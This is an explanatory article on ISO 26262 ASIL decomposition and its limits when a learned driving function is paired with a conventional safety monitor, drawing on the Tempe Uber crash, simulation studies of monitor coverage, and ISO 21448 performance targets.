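# ISO 26262 ASIL decomposition as a model for composing AI safeguards

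## How ISO 26262 splits a safety requirement between independent elements

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, which concerns harm caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Each safety requirement is given an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest), which determines how rigorously engineers must work to meet it. This rigour is expensive, and for a large body of software level D can be close to unaffordable. ASIL decomposition lets engineers replace one strict requirement with two redundant requirements at lower levels, provided that the elements carrying them (an element is any part of the system, hardware or software) are sufficiently independent. Developers of AI systems also combine imperfect safeguards in the hope that together they will be stronger than any one alone, so the car industry's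 rule, and especially its conditions, are worth studying.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition of ISO 26262 in 2011 for passenger cars, and the second, in 2018, added trucks, buses and motorcycles. Both editions cover only malfunctions. Schildbach (2018) points out in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that the standard does not cover harm caused by a system that behaves exactly as its designers intended. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such functional insufficiencies.

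The 2018 edition remains in force, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) still treats it as the baseline for production vehicles. A third edition is being prepared. ISO's catalogue has listed Part 9 of *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, which contains the decomposition rule, as "to be revised" since July 2024. Work on a new Part 3 began that October, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. ISO closed the comment period on a second working draft of Part 9 on 3 March 2026, and the formal enquiry and approval ballots are still to come.

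### From a hazard to an ASIL

Engineers begin by listing the ways a function could malfunction and the driving situations in which that would be dangerous. They then rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure, the frequency of the driving situation, runs from E0 to E4. Controllability runs from C0 (drivers can generally avoid the harm) to C3 (they can hardly avoid it, or can't at all). Schildbach expresses the rating as the sum of the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower, or a zero on any scale, gives QM ("quality management"), which means ordinary good engineering with no safety measures from ISO 26262.

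A powered sliding door that opens by itself on the motorway is an ASIL D hazard. A passenger could fall out and die (S3), cars spend much of their time moving (E4), and the driver can do very little about it (C3), which gives a sum of 10. A malfunction with the same severity and exposure, but that almost any driver could handle (C1), would come to 8, which is ASIL B.

Engineers then write a safety goal for the hazard, such as "the door shall not open while the car is moving". The goal takes the hazard's ASIL, and every requirement that they derive from the goal inherits it. A requirement that serves several goals takes the highest ASIL among them.

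In practice, the level changes which methods developers are expected to use. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives an example from the software part of the standard, which grades techniques for handling errors. The standard makes no recommendation for or against independent parallel redundancy at levels A and B, recommends it at C and highly recommends it at D. Hundreds of such entries, for testing, documentation and design, make up the difference between one ASIL and the next.

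### The permitted splits

Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) lists the allowed pairs in subclause 5.4.10. Documentation from No Magic, a modelling-software company, gives the same list as a table, down to level A.

| Level before the split | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), or B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| ASIL B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
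| ASIL A | A(A) + QM(A) |

In a label such as C(D), the first letter is the level to which engineers develop the element, and the letter in brackets is the level of the safety goal. The bracketed letter stays the same however often engineers split the requirement. For example, they can split a C(D) requirement again into B(D) and A(D). They may always choose higher levels than the table requires.

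*Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements*, by Azevedo, Parker and colleagues, expresses the table as arithmetic. QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, and a split is allowed if the parts add up to at least the original. A D requirement can therefore be split into two Bs (2 + 2 = 4), and each B can be split again to give four As.

The mnemonic is handy but slightly dangerous, because ASILs are ranks and the numbers don't measure anything. The definition of level B doesn't imply that two elements at that level are together as trustworthy as one at level D. A committee judged that they would be good enough under the right conditions. Two years before the first edition of ISO 26262, Ward, Jesty and Rivett complained in *Decomposition Scheme in Automotive Hazard Analysis* (2009) that safety standards had so far presented such ideas "without any justification".

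The arithmetic also covers only one hazard at a time, while real elements usually contribute to several. *A study of automatic allocation of automotive safety requirements in two modes* (Parker, Godof and colleagues, 2018) analyses a braking system in which the rear brakes fail if both the main and auxiliary batteries fail. That hazard is rated C, so B for one battery and A for the other would be enough. But losing both batteries also disables all four brakes, a hazard rated D, which needs one level more than B plus A provides. The full model had six hazards and 11,573 minimal combinations of failures that could cause them, so the study uses software to allocate the levels.

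The cheapest pair depends on which costs are counted. Azevedo and colleagues use a rough cost scale of 0, 10, 20, 40 and 50 for QM to D, with the largest jump between B and C. On that scale, B(D) + B(D) costs 40 and either alternative costs 50. Favaro and Piovesan (2011), in *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition*, conclude the opposite for the controller in their example. An even split would require two full processors running separately designed software, which they call prohibitively expensive, while an uneven split lets one of the two elements be small.

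Often one element performs the intended function and the other is a safety mechanism that only detects problems and intervenes, as when a conventional monitor supervises a learned driving function. Under subclause 5.4.7, the safety mechanism should then carry the higher level because, according to a note, safety mechanisms are generally smaller and less complex than the functions they guard. A few hundred lines of checking logic can go through the full level D process, which is probably infeasible for a few million lines of application software. In the extreme case, D(D) + QM(D), the mechanism must meet all the level D requirements and the function needs only ordinary quality management.

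The standard recommends this ("should") but does not require it, and practice varies. Favaro and Piovesan describe a variant that assigns level C to the main processor and level A to the safety element, because the project had to reuse an old component that was too simple for a higher level.

### The conditions

The table is the easy part. Two conditions decide whether engineers may use it at all. (Subclause numbers here are those of the 2011 edition; the 2018 edition keeps decomposition in Clause 5 and dependent failures in Clause 7.)

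Clause 5.4.4 requires each of the new requirements to satisfy the original requirement by itself. Two elements are redundant in the standard's sense if the safety goal still holds when either one fails. Elements that satisfy the original requirement only in combination are not redundant, because a failure in either one violates that requirement.

Under 5.4.3, the elements must be sufficiently independent, and here the vocabulary matters. exida, a company that certifies safety systems, sets out the definitions. A common cause failure is one event that makes several elements fail, such as a voltage spike that destroys two chips. A cascading failure is the failure of one element that makes another fail, as when a runaway program overwrites its neighbour's memory. Together they make up the dependent failures, those whose joint probability is not simply the product of the separate probabilities:

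$$P(A \cap B) \neq P(A)\,P(B)$$

Two elements are independent if they have no common cause failures or cascading failures that could violate a safety goal. Freedom from interference is a weaker condition because it rules out only cascading failures.

Decomposition requires independence, which people often confuse with freedom from interference. Schildbach lists the usual means of getting freedom from interference between programs on a vehicle's computers: hardware that protects each program's memory, a watchdog that enforces the order and timing of tasks, and protected messages between computers. All of these can work perfectly while both programs depend on the same clock, power supply and processor. The programs are then free from interference but not independent.

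Dependent failure analysis is the search for such links. To find common causes, the analyst lists everything the two elements share, including power, clock, sensors, memory, the operating system and the specification, and checks whether a single fault in any of these could disable both. To find cascades, the analyst traces how each element can affect the other through signals, shared memory or computing time. A link is a problem only if it can violate the safety goal. For example, if a shared power supply fails and the door motor stops, the door stays shut and no harm follows. If a link is dangerous, the engineers change the design or add protection, then repeat the analysis. The 2018 edition added guidance on this work, including an annex with a framework for finding dependent failures.

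*ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) restates the rule that redundant requirements inherit the initial ASIL if the analysis cannot show sufficient independence. A team that planned to split a level D requirement between two level B elements would then have to build both at level D, and would have been better off building a single level D element.

Plain duplication generally fails this test. Two copies of a program will make the same mistake on the same input, so ISO warns that identical redundancy is generally not sufficient to lower the level. Having separate teams write the program helps less than one would think, since Schildbach cites studies in which independent teams working on versions of the same software were likely to make the same errors. This is a problem for any split between two pieces of software, and it suggests that elements must differ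 in what they do, as well as in who wrote them, to be sufficiently independent.

Three further provisions prevent shortcuts. If the split is between two pieces of software, engineers must check independence at the level of the whole system, including hardware (5.4.6). The component that switches between redundant channels generally gets no ASIL reduction, because everything passes through it. If switching the element off does not prevent the harm, as with steering but not a door motor, the team must show that the redundant elements will be adequately available (5.4.8).

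Decomposition does not lower every obligation. The numerical targets for random hardware failures keep the level of the original requirement (5.4.5), so a chip that carries a QM(D) requirement still counts towards a level D hardware budget. Engineers must also integrate the two elements, and test them together, at the original level. The formal safety reviews follow the level of the safety goal, which the letter in brackets records. Decomposition therefore reduces the work of developing the elements, but not the work of showing that they function together.

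### A door and a steering system

Favaro and Piovesan use the example of a motor that must not start when the vehicle is above a certain speed. They don't specify what the motor does, but it could operate a powered door. The safety goal is level D, and the motor is in its safe state when it has no power. At first everything runs on one processor, so all of its software inherits level D.

They add a check: the motor must not run if the car's speed exceeds the threshold. This makes the car safer but doesn't change any ASIL, because adding a safety mechanism is not in itself a decomposition. Next they try to split the software, assigning D(D) to the check and QM(D) to the rest. But both programs use the same operating system, firmware, memory and arithmetic unit, and they conclude that there are too many issues to resolve. So they move the check into a small separate circuit with its own clock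 and power supply, which reads the speed and cuts off the motor's driver above the threshold. The circuit has no software and costs about a tenth as much as a full processor. It takes the D(D) requirement, and the main processor drops to QM(D).

The functional-safety blogger sakurai (2018) derives the same design from the requirements in *ASILデコンポジション (2)*, which makes it easier to see why the decomposition is valid. Both elements receive an identically worded requirement to send no "on" signal while the car is moving, and either one alone is enough to keep the door closed. If the software fails and commands the door to open at 100 km/h, the circuit has already cut the power. If the circuit fails, the software still doesn't command the door to open.

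In a careless version of this design, the software and the circuit might not be independent. Suppose both read the car's speed from the same sensor, and it sticks at zero while the car is moving. The software then treats the car as parked and opens the door when a child presses the button, because the circuit has also left the power on. This one fault defeats both elements even though they share no chip, clock or code, so the circuit needs its own speed signal.

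*The uses and abuses of ASIL decomposition in ISO 26262* (Ward and Crozier, 2012) is the standard reference for a split that fails. Its example, as reproduced in Sakurai (2020), is a car that steers with all four wheels. The original requirement, at level D, is that a failure of the wheel actuation must not leave the car without directional control. The split requires the front actuation to provide directional control as the electronic controller commands, at C(D), and the rear actuation to do the same, at A(D).

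This split violates 5.4.4, even though the table allows C plus A. If the front wheels jam at full left lock, rear steering cannot keep the car on the road, so the rear requirement does not satisfy the original by itself. The split also violates 5.4.3, because one controller commands both axles and a fault there misdirects all four wheels at once. To fix the design, the engineers would have to show that either axle can steer the car safely whatever the other is doing, and give each axle its own controller. Even then, the availability condition would also apply, because steering has to keep working.

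In *「ASIL」分解の誤解*, sakurai (2020) argues that the error was to divide the hardware into front and rear parts, each with its own ASIL, instead of dividing the requirement. Ward and Crozier prefer the term "requirements decomposition" for this reason. In a passage sakurai quotes, they describe encountering the question of how to break an ASIL D goal into ASIL B elements, as if the lower level were the objective. They call this the "building block" approach and reject it unless the architecture already has independent elements that each meet the requirement. Sakurai finds the same habit in Japanese industry, and Parker and colleagues partly blame the standard for offering few examples.

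### Why an ASIL is not a failure rate

Another mistake is to treat the letters as probabilities and reason that two level B elements can together meet a level D requirement because elements that each fail rarely will very rarely fail together.

ASILs exist largely because nobody could supply those probabilities. Hardware wears out and breaks at random, so engineers can estimate how often it will fail, measured in failures per billion hours, or "fit". Schildbach gives the targets as 10 fit for level D and 100 for levels C and B. Software fails because of mistakes that are there from the first day and show whenever the right input comes along. Azevedo and colleagues call the techniques for estimating the probability of such failures immature, and explain that ASILs instead prescribe how carefully people must build the software. Decomposition concerns that required care, and Favaro and Piovesan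 list the belief that it mainly concerns random failures as a common misconception.

Even for hardware, where failure rates do exist, the multiplication usually goes wrong. Sakurai describes the error as a common one. Take two elements that each fail at 100 fit, which is 10⁻⁷ per hour. Their product is 10⁻¹⁴, and it is tempting to write "per hour" after it. But the unit is now "per hour squared", which is not a failure rate. What is missing is the exposure time $T$, the period over which one failure can lie unnoticed until the other joins it. Over that period each element fails with a probability of about $\lambda T$, so both fail with a probability of about $\lambda_1\lambda_2T^2$. Dividing by $T$ gives the average hourly rate:

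$$\lambda_{\text{both}} \approx \lambda_1 \lambda_2 T$$

If a car is used for 10,000 hours over its life and the first failure goes undetected, the rate is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, ten thousand times the naive figure.

The corrected formula still assumes that the elements fail independently, and even a small violation of that assumption makes its estimate much too low. If 1% of each element's failures came from a cause that disabled both, that shared cause alone would contribute 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, ten times as many as independent failures that happen to coincide.

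## A learned driving function checked by a conventional monitor

A neural network that drives a car is a poor candidate for a high ASIL. Level D work depends on engineers being able to specify what the software must do and then check the code against that specification. But a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data, is specified mostly by its training examples. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) found that learned components are not yet good enough for safety-critical work, partly because their statistical methods give too little weight to rare situations. The uneven split, D(D) + QM(D), appears to avoid this problem by letting the network stay at a low level if a small, conventional component at level D keeps it from doing harm.

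### The monitor and its envelope

Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, proposed this arrangement, which they call a monitor/actuator pair. They saw significant obstacles to certifying autonomy algorithms and thought it more realistic to design the car so that existing software safety methods would still suffice. Their actuator is the complex component that works out where to go and drives the car, and can contain a great deal of machine learning. The monitor is a separate, simpler component that checks the driving and can stop it.

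Engineers first define a safety envelope, the set of conditions in which the car is safe whatever the reason for its behaviour. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a simple envelope is that the distance $d$ to the obstacle must exceed the stopping distance:

$$d > v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ the delay before the brakes act and $a$ the deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a delay of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², the minimum distance is about 21 metres. The check needs a distance, a speed and a few lines of arithmetic. It works the same way whether the obstacle is a pedestrian or a bin, and regardless of why the network drove towards it.

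The monitor then has the high ASIL and the driving component a low one. When the car is about to leave the envelope, the monitor shuts the driving function down. If the design works, a mistake by the network interrupts service but doesn't endanger anyone. This is a very good trade-off for a slow shuttle on a private site. Koopman and Wagner recommend starting in restricted conditions and relaxing the restrictions in phases.

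The paper gives two caveats. The pair switches itself off in response to a failure, so a moving car needs something else to take over. As in any decomposition, the team must also validate that the two components are independent, and can't infer this from their being separate.

Each decomposed requirement must satisfy the original safety requirement by itself, which is also demanding here because the monitor has to keep the car safe however badly the network drives. Developing the monitor to ASIL D gives confidence that it applies its rule correctly, but not that the rule catches every dangerous situation.

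### A fallback for a moving car

*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) explains why switching off is not enough. A car that stops when it detects a critical error can create a new danger, for example in the fast lane of a motorway or in a tunnel. The car has to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a standstill at the side of the road, and getting there takes some driving.

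They therefore add a second, simpler driving system alongside the main one, which does the everyday driving. This safety supervisor also observes the road, assesses the situation, and plans and executes manoeuvres, but only well enough to make an emergency stop or pull over within a limited time. They favour transparent algorithms based on physical models for the supervisor, because engineers can verify them. They argue against relying on a duplicate of the main system because it would be as hard to verify as the original, and a common cause could disable both. If the two full systems were built differently, it would be unclear which one to trust when they disagreed.

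This fallback adds complexity that the table of permitted splits doesn't show. Putting level D on the monitor was attractive because the monitor was small. A supervisor that can find a gap in traffic and pull over must perceive other vehicles and predict their movements, which is fairly close to the task that engineers found too hard to certify. Ten seconds of cautious driving is much easier than a whole journey, but each manoeuvre added to the supervisor gives less reason to expect it to be simple.

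Törngren and colleagues also want the supervisor to take over whenever necessary and at no other time. These aims conflict in practice, because a cautious threshold produces false alarms, and an unnecessary emergency stop risks a rear-end collision.

### Coverage changes when the network does

The monitor's coverage is the fraction of the dangerous situations produced by the driving component that the monitor detects and resolves. If the driving component alone would crash at a rate $r_C$ per kilometre, and the monitor has coverage $c$, the whole car crashes at the rate

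$$r_{\text{car}} = r_C\,(1 - c)$$

This formula seems to make testing practical. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, a technical brief by Topan, Anand and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA, gives the usual target for a self-driving car as at most one fatality in 10⁷ to 10⁸ hours of driving. It adds that demonstrating an error rate with 95% confidence takes about three times as many error-free hours as the rate allows per error, so even the easier target needs about thirty million hours.

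Now suppose the network produces a dangerous situation once in 10,000 hours and the monitor resolves 99.9% of them. The car would then crash once in ten million hours. A team could support the two figures with roughly 30,000 hours of driving without a dangerous situation and 3,000 simulated emergencies without a miss. After retraining the network, the team would need to measure only the first figure again, because the monitor would not have changed.

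Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) call this solution illusory in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. A monitor handles some kinds of dangerous situation better than others, so its coverage depends on how often the network produces each kind, and training the network changes those frequencies.

To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a network to drive in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city traffic, by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). They saved the network at five stages of training. The monitor, which stayed the same throughout, was conventional software that tracked obstacles with lidar, a laser sensor the network did not use, and braked when an obstacle came too close for the car's speed.

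The test set combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds into 2,400 scenarios. Each version of the network drove every scenario without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the same drives with the monitor, let it brake during the last two seconds before each crash, and counted the crashes it prevented.

Training made the network a better driver. In ordinary traffic its own crash rate fell from 0.95 per kilometre at stage 1 to 0.29 at stage 5. But coverage fell as well, from 0.76 to 0.57. With twice as many other vehicles on the road, Terrosi and colleagues obtained these results:

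| Training stage | Network alone (crashes per km) | Coverage | Network with monitor (crashes per km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.2784 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.1725 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.2204 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.2133 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.204 |

Between stages 2 and 5 the network's own crash rate fell by 26%, while the whole car's rate rose by 18%:

$$0.69 \times (1 - 0.75) = 0.1725 \qquad 0.51 \times (1 - 0.60) = 0.204$$

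At stage 2, the monitor prevented about 0.52 crashes per kilometre and missed 0.17. At stage 5, it prevented 0.31 and missed 0.20. The extra training had removed two-fifths of the crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, and had slightly increased those it could not prevent.

The whole car also got worse between these stages in the other three traffic conditions, although in ordinary traffic the rise was only from 0.12 to 0.125, which could easily be chance. A team that measured coverage at stage 2 and assumed it still held at stage 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four conditions. The simulated car had 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

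The monitor's coverage is the probability that it succeeds given that the network has failed. Retraining the network changes which failures occur, so it changes the coverage even when the monitor stays the same. Separate hardware does not prevent this. The monitor and the network already used different sensors and methods, so a search for shared components could have found almost none. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that teams must assess the network and the monitor together after every change to the network, which is far more work than assessing each alone.

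The researchers acknowledge the experiment's limits. The simulated car was very unsafe, and even the best combination crashed about once every eight kilometres. They offer the result as proof that the effect exists, but they do not estimate how common it is in mature vehicles or know how often other training runs would show it. They do establish that a safety argument cannot assume that coverage is constant.

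The set-up favoured the monitor in one respect, because its interventions could never cause a crash. In the two conditions with extra vehicles, false alarms doubled between stages 1 and 5, to 0.8% of the time steps in which the car was safe. At ten steps per second, that is nearly five false alarms a minute. A real car that braked each time would be undriveable, and making the monitor less sensitive would probably reduce its coverage.

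### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90, had a factory-installed conventional emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. The system was off during the crash because Uber had designed the car to disable it whenever Uber's own software was driving.

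The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the companies' two reasons. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for choosing between the two systems if both commanded braking. Engineers who find such links between two elements would normally redesign them, but here the remedy was to do without one.

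Uber's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and something else, and with each change it ignored her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before hard emergency braking, partly to keep the car from braking for false alarms. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if hard braking could still prevent the crash, and by then it was too late. The car hit her at 39 mph.

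Volvo later simulated how its own automatic braking system would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the outcome. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Because all 20 simulated cases are versions of one crash, 17 out of 20 doesn't measure the system's coverage. But together the tests are fairly good evidence that a conventional monitor would have prevented the collision or reduced the impact speed that night.

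With the Volvo system off, the only monitor was the operator in the driver's seat. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and spent 34% of the car's moving time on public roads looking down towards it. The NTSB found that her distraction was the probable cause, and that Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its operators contributed.

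The NTSB also described such distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency". The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. A person who watches a system that seldom fails becomes worse at catching its failures. This is a second way for coverage to depend on the component being checked, and it means that a human monitor's coverage may well fall as the software improves.

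Uber had solved both technical problems by the time it resumed testing in December 2018. It had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system has priority in an emergency. Volvo's braking now stayed active while Uber's software drove.

### Two driving stacks in one production car

Carmakers now sell a version of this pair to the public. The software in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA comes from NVIDIA, which describes it as an end-to-end AI stack for the core driving alongside a "parallel classical safety stack" that adds redundancy and guardrails. A stack is the full set of software from sensing to control, and "end-to-end" means that a trained model turns sensor data directly into a path for the car. The two companies' city-driving assistant has launched in China and North America. La Rocco reported in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* in October 2026 that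 it would reach Stuttgart and Munich at the end of the year. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it at all times and take over when needed.

Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the two stacks provide redundancy across sensing, planning and execution. NVIDIA's DRIVE AV product page describes the conventional stack as "safety-certified". NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* refers to "independent safety checks" on the AI driving model but gives no analysis to show that the checks are independent.

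NVIDIA cites several outside assessments, but none of them, as NVIDIA describes them, shows that the two stacks fail independently. Kani lists conformity with ASIL D for the operating system, DriveOS 6.0, and an assessment by the testing company TÜV Rheinland against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems. Topan and colleagues add TÜV Rheinland's assessment of the safety planning for a Level 4 system, which needs no human fallback. An ASIL D operating system can help keep programs from interfering with one another, but if both stacks run on it, it is also a shared component.

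An outsider would need to know two things to judge the pair as a decomposition: which sensors, computers and maps the stacks share, and how often the conventional stack resolves the dangerous situations that the AI stack produces. That rate would need regular updating. In NVIDIA's announcement of the CLA software, Kani promises vehicles that are "perpetually improving through data and software", and each improvement to the AI stack could change the rate, as it did in the simulated car.

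ISO 26262 generally allows no reduction in ASIL for the component that chooses between the stacks. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, counts a "policy and safety evaluator" as part of the full system. If this evaluator makes the choice, the safety of the whole system depends on it.

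Soares, in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, describes the same arrangement of parallel stacks in a car intended for Level 4 robotaxi services. According to NVIDIA's safety report, a Level 2 system may return control to the driver after a failure, but a Level 3 or 4 system must keep operating until it reaches a minimal risk condition. If one stack failed in the robotaxi, the other would have to bring the car to safety alone, like the supervisor that Törngren and colleagues describe.

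The "classical" stack may also use machine learning. The same safety report associates the older, modular generation of self-driving software with "multiple deep neural networks" for perception. If the conventional stack recognises pedestrians with a trained network, the high-ASIL side contains the kind of component that the split was supposed to confine to the low-ASIL side. Fog or glare could then cause perception errors in both stacks at once.

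## A perception model with no safety rating: ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

A camera and a neural network can work as designed and still miss a pedestrian in fog. Nothing has broken, so the hazard falls under ISO 21448, which covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). The limit of the camera or the network is a functional insufficiency, and the fog that turns this limit into dangerous behaviour is a triggering condition.

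Slides by Simkin (2021) distinguish insufficiencies of specification from insufficiencies of performance. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver watching the road. The paper gives an example of each kind of insufficiency. If nobody wrote a requirement for the car to slow down for potholes, hitting them at full speed is not a malfunction. If the requirement is to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, no current perception system can meet it every time. ISO 26262 expects engineers to fix each error they find, so it is a poor fit for a component that engineers know will sometimes be wrong.

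ISO 21448 therefore judges performance and assigns no ASILs. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the procedure. Engineers first set aside any hazardous behaviour that is generally controllable or harms nobody. For the rest, they choose an acceptance criterion (the level of risk they would consider reasonable) and a validation target (the evidence that would show the car meets that criterion).

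The standard's example is an automatic emergency brake that brakes for no reason. The criterion is that this must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Engineers divide the distance that all vehicles in a market drive each year by the number of rear-end collisions to get the average distance between collisions. The validation target is then enough test driving to show that false braking is rarer than these collisions.

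A team could follow the ASIL D process and still produce a detector that misses too many pedestrians. ISO's scope statement for Part 9, which covers decomposition, excludes "the nominal performance" of electrical and electronic systems. Giving an element a lower ASIL therefore doesn't determine how well it has to perceive.

### A QM hazard beside the motorway

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and their fellow safety engineers at the chip company Qualcomm examine a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception model decides whether the car is on a suitable road. In the hazardous scenario, the car is on a similar road close to a motorway, but the model places it on the motorway. The system offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car follows a wrongly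 computed path out of its lane and into another vehicle.

Under ISO 26262, they rate the hazard S2 (severe injuries, but survival is probable), E2 (low exposure) and C2 (normally controllable). These add up to 6, one below the threshold for ASIL A, so the hazard is rated QM. In their table, they also describe it as "not safety relevant" because the driver is responsible for using the system only where it is allowed.

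The team's SOTIF analysis also gives S2 and C2, but it doesn't rate exposure at this stage. Because both ratings are above zero, the team must assess the residual risk and compare it with an acceptance criterion. The team can take the rarity of the situation into account in that comparison, but must make the comparison however rare the situation is.

Abbaspour and colleagues don't calculate the residual risk. They assume it is too high for the sake of the example, so the case illustrates the two procedures but is very little evidence of how dangerous such systems are. The QM rating also depends on C2. They point out that drivers may not know the conditions for safe hands-off driving, which is a reason to doubt C2, and with C3 the hazard would be ASIL A.

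The paper's remedy is to check the car's location with GPS, camera and radar. It also proposes two targets for the model, neither of which follows from a QM rating. The model should classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, and it should make at most one false classification in ten hours. These targets don't fit together well. The model must produce a confidence score at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours, so a 1% error rate would allow 1,800 false classifications in that time. The paper calls its list of requirements a proof of concept, and the stricter target is the more useful one. At 100 km/h, it allows one false classification per 1,000 km. The paper's example of a SOTIF target is one undesired event per million kilometres, so at most one false classification in a thousand can lead to such an event if that target is to be met.

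The same applies to a D(D) + QM(D) split between a conventional monitor and a perception network. If the network's missed detections can contribute to harm, engineers still need a performance target for it under ISO 21448. They also need one for the monitor, since its lidar may not detect objects in the fog.

Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system in which ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 complement each other. Even a driver holding the wheel can't control extreme steering, so an ASIL D mechanism limits the steering force. Within that limit the driver can correct a drifting car, so lane keeping itself is QM, with a separate ISO 21448 target of, say, one failure per 1,000 hours. This works because the limiter needs no information about the road and the driver can correct the remaining errors. In a Level 3 car the driver isn't watching, so safety depends on the perception system.

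### Three channels, none good enough alone

Werling and colleagues illustrate the safety design of a Level 3 system with a scenario in which the vehicle ahead swerves around a car stopped partly in the lane. Avoiding a collision with the stopped car is an ASIL B requirement, and the risk budget allows five failures in ten million encounters. Demonstrating that rate for the whole system would take about two million encounters without a failure, which is infeasible.

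The proposed solution has three channels, based on radar, camera and lidar, each with its own neural network trained on separate data. The car makes an emergency stop if at least two of the three signal for one. This redundancy greatly reduces the testing needed. In a simplified example, the three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. If they fail independently, the estimated probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the combined system as a single unit would take about 100,000 encounters to support the same estimate.

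Werling and colleagues conclude that all three channels must stay at level B, even though the design looks ideal for decomposition because an error in one channel can't stop the car from braking. Clause 5.4.4 requires each channel to satisfy the original requirement by itself, and none does, because each sometimes misses the obstacle.

Rewriting the requirement as a permitted failure rate wouldn't help. A channel that misses one obstacle in 1,000 is far from the permitted five in ten million, and if one channel were that reliable, there would be little need for the other two. The decomposition rule was written for elements that each perform the whole function when they work, but redundant perception combines elements that are inadequate on their own. Werling and colleagues consider this a limitation of ISO 26262 and suggest that a revised version could permit a numerical analysis of how software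 faults and performance limits interact, once engineers agree on the assumptions.

### Fog as a common cause

That analysis would also have to cover independence, because two sensors can pass an ordinary dependent failure analysis and still fail together. Werling and colleagues report that radar and lidar algorithms both sometimes struggle to tell a stationary object from the background, so both may miss the same stopped car, even though the sensors use different physics and need not share a chip or code. For perception, engineers therefore also have to look for shared triggering conditions.

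The mathematics comes from research on software. *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (2015) cites experiments and a 1985 statistical model by Eckhardt and Lee showing that separately written versions of a program do not always fail independently. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) also discusses the model.

Let $\theta(x)$ be the difficulty of an input $x$, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen version of the program fails on it. Two separately developed versions then both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

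$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = \big(E[\theta(X)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(\theta(X)\big)$$

The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Even two teams that work separately will produce programs that fail together more often than by chance, because some inputs are hard for everyone.

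In this invented example, two sensors each miss 5% of objects in fog and 0.05% otherwise, and 1% of objects appear in fog. Within each kind of weather, the sensors' misses are independent.

| Weather | Share of objects | Missed by each sensor | Missed by both, per million objects overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1% | 5% | 25 |
| Clear | 99% | 0.05% | 0.25 |

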